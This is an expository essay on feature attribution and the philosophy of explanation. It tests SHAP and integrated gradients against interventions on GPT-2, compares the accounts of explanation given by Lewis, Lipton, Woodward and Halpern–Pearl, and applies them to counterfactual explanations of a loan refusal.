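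Across 116 features, the size of the attributions had a rank correlation of only 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, for both SHAP and integrated gradients. Neither method reliably predicted the direction of the effect. However, the attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations between 0.42 and 0.80). Methods can use the same baseline and rule and miss the same things, so their agreement is poor evidence that they have found the causes.

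The experiment is weaker evidence against the methods than these figures suggest, because the attributions explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2's own behaviour. A probe may rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses when it chooses the next word, and an attribution to that feature would still be correct for the probe. The low correlations are a good reason not to use a probe's attributions to predict what the language model will do.

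Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause, attributions identified the features that had changed with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they removed the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.52. This resembles the problem with black pixels. A feature that responds to the missing word is now inactive. If it is also inactive in most of the baseline texts, it differs little from the baseline and gets little credit. A better way to find the effect of something absent is to compare the sentence with a version that contains it.

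### Inferences that survive

Completeness supports one exact counterfactual. If we replaced every feature with its baseline value, the output would change by the sum of the attributions. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's attribution is the exact effect of replacing it.

A non-zero attribution supports a weaker conclusion about a single feature. With Baseline Shapley, it means that switching this feature alone changes the output for some combination of actual and baseline values of the other features. With integrated gradients, it means that the output is sensitive to the feature somewhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Both methods therefore show dependence under some circumstances, much like the older Halpern–Pearl definitions, which let other variables take values they did not actually have. The conclusion fails for some versions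 of the Shapley value, which can give non-zero attributions to features the model never uses, as Sundararajan and Najmi point out.

A model can use a feature that has no statistical association with the target it predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, integrated gradients and other popular methods for crediting these "suppressor" variables. For example, suppose a scan's brightness depends on both a disease and the scanner's exposure setting, and a model subtracts the exposure to isolate the disease. The exposure has nothing to do with who is ill, but changing it would change the model's output. Crediting the exposure describes the model correctly but is misleading to a doctor looking for signs of disease.

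We can make stronger forecasts if we know something about the form of the model. When a model adds up separate functions of its features, each attribution is exactly how much the output would drop if we set that feature to its baseline value, whatever the values of the other features. If the model is also linear, we can forecast the effect of other changes. For example, if a feature has a baseline of 2, a value of 5 and an attribution of 6, each further unit adds 2 to the output. To make such a forecast for a neural network, an engineer first has to run it on changed inputs to check that it is close to linear around the original input.

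## From attribution to explanation

Naming a cause of an outcome does not always explain it. Mr Barnett's birth, for example, was a cause of his death but does not explain it. The difference is easy to miss in everyday language because "the arsenic caused his death" and "he died because of the arsenic" sound like the same claim. According to *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, psychologists use the word "attribution" for both.

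### The history of an event

Lewis's *Causal Explanation* holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the driver's drunkenness and everything that led to them. It also includes the birth of the driver's grandmother and the availability of petrol. If one person calls the tyre the cause and another blames the driver's upbringing, Lewis thinks they can agree about the whole history and differ only about which part matters for their purposes.

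An explanation can give information about an event's causal history without naming a cause. If someone asks why a CIA agent was in the room when a head of state died, "just coincidence" is an explanation because it rules out a plot. Even the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" rules out some possibilities, such as a merchant secretly giving opium users a different drug.

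An explanation can therefore be true but poor. It may contain too little information, repeat what the listener already knows, or concern a part of the event's history that the listener did not ask about. Lewis points out that a description of Melbourne's tram network can have the same faults, so he sees no need for a special theory of what makes explanations good. He also denies that a good explanation must show that the event was likely, since it should not make an unlikely event seem likely.

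### Why this rather than that?

People often add a contrast to indicate which part of an event's causal history they want. Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford, because Monash University invited him. He also liked visiting places where he had friends, but that would have been a reason for going to Oxford too. On his account, we explain why E happened rather than F by citing a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F if F had happened.

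Lipton objects in *Making a Difference* that this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose Oxford had also invited Lewis. The invitation from Monash would still meet the condition, because it was a cause of his going there and would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But it would no longer explain why he chose Monash.

To explain why E happened rather than F, Lipton's difference condition requires a cause of E and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of F's not happening. The invitation from Monash therefore explains the choice only if Oxford did not send one. The condition also works when E and F could both have happened. Suppose India has a famine after a drought because the government had not stored enough food. The drought explains why the famine happened that year rather than in earlier years, when it rained. The lack of stored food, not the drought, explains why the famine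 happened in India rather than in another country that had the same drought but enough food stored. Unlike contrastive causation, this account treats the question as contrastive, but not the causal claims. The drought and the lack of stored food were both causes of the famine, whichever question we ask.

Lipton thinks contrasts help because a bare "why?" is vague. Someone who asks why there was a famine wants to know what would have been different beforehand if there had been none. This is a backtracking counterfactual with many possible answers. If we compare the famine year with earlier years, we hold fixed whatever those years had in common with it, including the lack of food reserves, and the drought remains as the difference.

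Lewis barred backtracking from tests of causation, but Lipton argues that Lewis's own account of contrasts needs it. To judge that friendship would have been a cause of a trip to Oxford, we have to imagine Lewis writing different letters and booking different tickets. If everything stayed the same until a last-minute miracle put him in Oxford, we could not say which of his reasons had caused the trip. This objection seems right, but it does not undermine the ban. We can reason backwards to find a difference worth investigating, then reason forwards to check whether it was a cause.

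Lipton acknowledges that the difference condition is incomplete. For example, the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there was no second thermometer for which the temperature did not rise. He also leaves open what an explanation must include when two cases differ in several ways.

### What if things had been different?

Woodward (1997) emphasises patterns of counterfactual dependence more than the history of a single event. On his view, an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". It combines the actual values of the causes with a generalisation that links them to the effect, and together these must show how the effect would have changed if the causes had taken other values.

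For example, the electric field at a distance r from a long, straight, charged wire has strength λ/(2πrε₀), where λ is the charge per unit length and ε₀ is a constant. We can derive this from Coulomb's law and the shape of the wire, and use the same law to work out what the field would be if the wire were bent into a loop. The colour of the wire does not belong in the explanation, because repainting it would not change the field. Similarly, a man's birth control pills do not explain why he is not pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them.

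A generalisation does not have to hold everywhere to explain something. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks. That rule explains the force over the range where it holds. A generalisation that holds under more kinds of change lets us answer more questions, and in that respect it explains more.

By this standard, Shapley values alone do not explain much, because giving the causes of a fire equal credit for it does not show whether the fire would still have happened without one of them.

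### Starting from what the listener knows

Halpern and Pearl built the listener into their definition of explanation in 2005. Their idea was that we explain an outcome by supplying a fact that the listener was unsure of and that would, if true, be a cause of the outcome in any situation the listener considers possible. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues use a later version by Halpern. Let K be a set of situations, which we can take to be those that the listener considered possible before learning of the outcome. Then X = x is an explanation of the outcome relative to K if it meets four conditions:

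- **Cause.** In every situation in K where X = x and the outcome both hold, some part of X = x belongs to an actual cause of the outcome.
- **Sufficiency.** In every situation in K, setting X to x would bring about the outcome.
- **Minimality.** No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.
- **Possibility.** X = x and the outcome both hold in at least one situation in K.

Suppose that a fire needs both a petrol leak and a lit match. For someone who already knew about one of these, the other is enough to explain the fire. Someone who knew about neither needs to hear about both, because a match would not have started the fire on a dry floor and, for all they know, the floor was dry.

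Lewis would say that telling people what they already know is bad explaining but could still be an explanation. He would also accept "someone dropped a match" as an explanation for the person who knew about neither cause, since it is true information about the fire's history. Halpern and Pearl's definition is stricter because the facts we supply, together with what the listener knows, must be enough for the outcome.

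### The flagpole and its shadow

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the modern debate began with the deductive-nomological model, whose most influential advocate was Carl Hempel. On this model, we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts.

Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole is the best-known counterexample to Hempel's model of explanation. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. Given the sun's position and the fact that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. Both deductions fit the model, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

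The causal accounts all correctly imply that the pole's height explains the shadow's length, and not the reverse. For Lewis, the height of the pole is part of the shadow's causal history, but not vice versa. Lipton's condition requires a cause, and the shadow did not cause the height. On Woodward's account, sawing 2 metres off the pole would shorten the shadow to 8 metres, but shortening the shadow with a lamp would not change the pole. The shadow fails Halpern and Pearl's first condition for the same reason. The shadow is still good evidence of the pole's height for someone who cannot see the top.

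In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen replied with a story in which someone builds a tower to a particular height so that its shadow will reach a particular spot. The shadow's length then seems to explain the tower's height. A causal theorist can answer that the builder's wish for a shadow of that length caused the height, and the wish came before both the tower and its shadow.

Jansson argues in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement* that causal theories would have difficulty accounting for disputes about what explains what, even if we settled which relations are causal and found no convincing examples of non-causal explanation. Jansson thinks this difficulty threatens these theories' account of why explanations run in one direction. Lewis could treat some of these disputes as differences of interest, like the dispute about the crash, but that reply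 would not work if both sides wanted the same information and agreed about the causes.

### How much of the mechanism?

Some philosophers think that explaining an effect requires describing the mechanism that produced it, meaning the parts involved and how they work together. A randomised trial may show that a drug helps patients recover without showing how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports that Carl Craver extends this criticism to the Hodgkin–Huxley model of how nerve cells fire. The model includes the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane but not the molecules that open and close them, so Craver calls it a "mechanism sketch".

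Lewis can accept the steps between a drug and a recovery as further information about the recovery's history. A doctor may need to know those steps to predict whether the drug will still work alongside another one, but may need only the trial result to decide whether to prescribe it to a typical patient.

Other philosophers argue that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens starts from the complete physical story and removes or weakens every part that the outcome did not require. If a rock breaks a window, the exact angle of the rock affects where the pieces land but does not belong in an explanation of why the window broke. Strevens needs a limit, because otherwise "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window" would be a better explanation than "a rock hit it", since it assumes less. He therefore lets us group causes only if they are similar in their fundamental physics.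 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether physics provides a principled way to judge this similarity, and notes that biologists apply the same equations to very different pairs of predators and prey.

Strevens seems right that an explanation should identify the relevant factors. A complete list of a neural network's calculations would describe how it rejected a loan application, but the applicant could not tell from the list which parts of her application mattered.

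### Explanations without causes

Lewis claimed that every explanation of a particular event is causal, and he considered three apparent exceptions.

A ray of light travelling from A to B through a block of uneven glass passes through C because C is on the quickest route. But C's position on that route does not cause the light to pass through it, since light does not plan its route and the glass beyond C has not yet affected it. Lewis replies that the explanation still gives causal information, because a listener who knows some optics can infer from it something about how the glass bent the ray.

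In another case, a star stops collapsing because any denser state would violate the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of quantum physics. Nothing pushes back against the collapse, so Lewis treats the explanation as negative information about the star's history, namely that nothing made it stop.

The last case is Walt, who is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. The antibodies do not cause his immunity, because his immunity consists of having them. Lewis accepts that this is a non-causal explanation, but says it explains a general fact, that something protects Walt, rather than an event.

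The reply about the star is the least convincing. If a star had stopped collapsing by chance, it would also be true that nothing made it stop. The exclusion principle adds that the star could not have collapsed any further, and this seems to explain why it stopped.

Woodward's approach does not have to exclude such cases, because we can answer a what-if question without citing a cause. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by 3. She would have succeeded with 24. We could therefore keep the what-if questions and drop the requirement that explanations be causal. But then we would need another reason to deny that the length of a pole's shadow explains the pole's height. The pole would have been shorter if its shadow had been shorter, provided we backtrack and keep the sun where it was.

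### Three explanations of one refusal

A simple loan decision shows how these accounts apply to a model. Suppose a lender approves an application if the applicant's income and savings, in thousands of pounds, total at least 50. One applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 10, so the lender refuses her. We can explain the refusal in at least three ways.

| Kind of explanation | Result | What she learns |
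|---|---|---|
| Attribution, compared with an approved applicant who has 45 and 15 | −15 for income, −5 for savings | Why her total is 20 lower than the other applicant's |
| Counterfactual explanation | 10 more of either would have been enough | What would have changed the decision |
| Sufficiency explanation | An income of 30 ensures refusal while savings stay below 20 | What could have changed without affecting the decision |

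All three are correct, but she could easily misread the attribution. She might take the −15 for income to mean that she needs to earn 15 more, when 10 would have been enough. The figures also change if we attribute the yes-or-no decision instead of the total. Lowering the other applicant's income from 45 to 30 is enough for a refusal, but lowering their savings from 15 to 10 is not, so baseline Shapley attributes the refusal entirely to income. She might conclude that her savings made no difference, although the lender would have approved her with 10 more in savings.

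Lipton's condition gives further answers if she compares herself with other people. If the lender approved a neighbour with an income of 40 and savings of 10, the difference in income explains why it approved him rather than her. If his income was 30 and his savings were 20, the difference in savings explains it.

On Halpern and Pearl's definition, the explanation depends on what the person asking already knows. An adviser who knows that she earns 30 but not what she has saved needs to hear about her savings, while an adviser who knows that she has saved at most 15 but not what she earns needs to hear about her income.

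Anyone who knows the lender's rule and the applicants' figures can work out all these answers, so by Woodward's standard the rule is part of a better explanation than any single answer. But a lender may want to keep its rule secret, and a neural network's rule may be too complicated for anyone to understand.

### The nearest approval

In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the method as a search for the input c that minimises

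loss(f(c), y) + λ × distance(c, x)

Here x is the actual input and y is the output the person wants. The loss is small when the model's output f(c) is close to y, and λ determines how much the search favours inputs close to x. The search resembles Lewis's comparison of possible worlds, except that the programmer has to define closeness.

The choice of distance can determine the advice. If we measure distance by adding the two changes, the applicant's nearest approvals include 10 more income, 10 more savings and 5 more of each. If we square the changes before adding them, 5 more of each is the nearest. If we instead divide each change by how much the feature typically varies among applicants, say 15 for income and 5 for savings, and add the results, the nearest approval is 10 more income. None of these distances measures how hard it would be for her to make the change. A later method, DiCE,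 looks for several counterfactuals that differ from each other, so people can see more than one option.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Mothilal and colleagues use counterfactuals to define two scores for a feature. Its necessity is how often changing it alone would change the decision. Its sufficiency is how often the decision would stay the same if we kept that feature's value fixed and changed the others. The scores resemble the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, but they apply to a model's output over a chosen range of inputs.

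Suppose the refused applicant's possible incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and her possible savings evenly from 0 to 25. If only her income changes, she is approved when it is at least 40, so the necessity of her income is 0.6. If her income stays at 30 and her savings vary, she is refused whenever her savings are below 20, so the sufficiency of her income is 0.8. The same calculations for her savings give a necessity of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.4. A wider range of savings would make the savings more necessary and the income less sufficient.

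Mothilal and colleagues tested SHAP and another popular attribution method, LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near the input. They used 200 cases from each of three data sets on income and credit. For each case, they took a feature that SHAP or LIME had ranked in the top three and used Wachter and colleagues' method and DiCE to look for counterfactuals that changed only that feature. In a German credit data set with 20 features, the necessity of the top features was never above 50 per cent and often below 30. Changing the features outside the top three nearly always produced a counterfactual. The top features also had a sufficiency close to zero in two of the data sets.

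These results show that a highly ranked feature may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a decision, but the scores make the features look less important than they are. In the German data, the comparison is between changing one feature and changing 17. The necessity score also counts only distinct counterfactuals. In data from the lender LendingClub, the top feature was usually the loan grade, which has seven levels. Changing the grade alone can produce at most six counterfactuals, so its necessity cannot exceed 75 per cent if researchers ask for eight.

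Mothilal and colleagues define sufficiency as a probability but measure it more strictly, by whether a search can find counterfactuals without changing the feature. For our applicant, a search that kept her income at 30 would soon find counterfactuals with savings of 20 or more. Her income would then score zero for sufficiency, although an income of 30 leads to refusal for 80 per cent of the savings we considered.

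Mothilal and colleagues also examined a model that used more than 200 features to predict whether a hospital would admit a patient. DiCE ranked information from triage highest, LIME ranked the patient's main complaint highest, and SHAP ranked demographic features highest. Since these methods measure different things, all three rankings may be correct, but an analyst who used only one could misjudge what the model relies on.

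More recent work, such as Urbaniak and colleagues' PCI, combines the two ideas. In 2025 Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues defined an explanation of a network's output as a smallest set of input values that preserves the output when every other input takes a "neutral" value. This is equivalent to Halpern's definition if the inputs do not affect each other, but income and savings probably do.

The explanation depends on the choice of neutral values, so the baseline problem returns. If the neutral values are an income of 45 and savings of 15, the applicant's income alone explains the refusal, because 30 + 15 is less than 50. If neutral savings are 25, the explanation has to include both features, because 30 + 25 is more than 50. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues contrast their approach with logic-based methods, which consider every possible value of the other inputs. Those methods would also require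 both features here, because the applicant would have been approved with savings of 20 or more.

### The decision and the fact it predicts

A lender may refuse an applicant because its model predicts that she would not repay. Her low income might explain the prediction, but if she had received the loan and defaulted, the cause might have been illness or the loss of her job. If she would have repaid in full, there would be no default to explain, but the refusal would still have the same explanation.

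LendingClub, for example, gave each loan a grade to indicate whether the borrower would repay, based on factors that included the borrower's credit score. Mothilal and colleagues found that LIME ranked the grade as the most important feature in 98 per cent of cases, and SHAP in 73 per cent. The grade may well explain the model's predictions, since changing it often changes them. But the grade indicates repayment much as a barometer indicates a storm, so entering a better grade would not make a borrower more likely to repay unless the grade also affected her interest rate.

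A model can reverse the direction of explanation. Suppose we train a model to estimate the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, and it estimates a height of 10 metres from a 10-metre shadow. The shadow length is a cause of this estimate and explains it, because entering 8 metres would have produced a lower one. It does not explain why the pole is 10 metres tall, because the pole's height causes the length of the shadow.

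For the same reason, advice that would change a lender's decision may not make the applicant more likely to repay. The refused applicant could borrow 10 from a friend on the day she applies and report it as savings. The lender would approve her, as the counterfactual explanation implies, but she would have another debt and might be less likely to repay.

Sometimes one feature helps explain both the model's score and the borrower's behavior. Low income lowers the applicant's score, and it may also make borrowers miss payments. The lender can establish the first claim by changing the income entry and running the model again. It needs evidence about borrowers to establish the second, such as whether people repay more reliably after their incomes rise for reasons unrelated to how careful they are with money.
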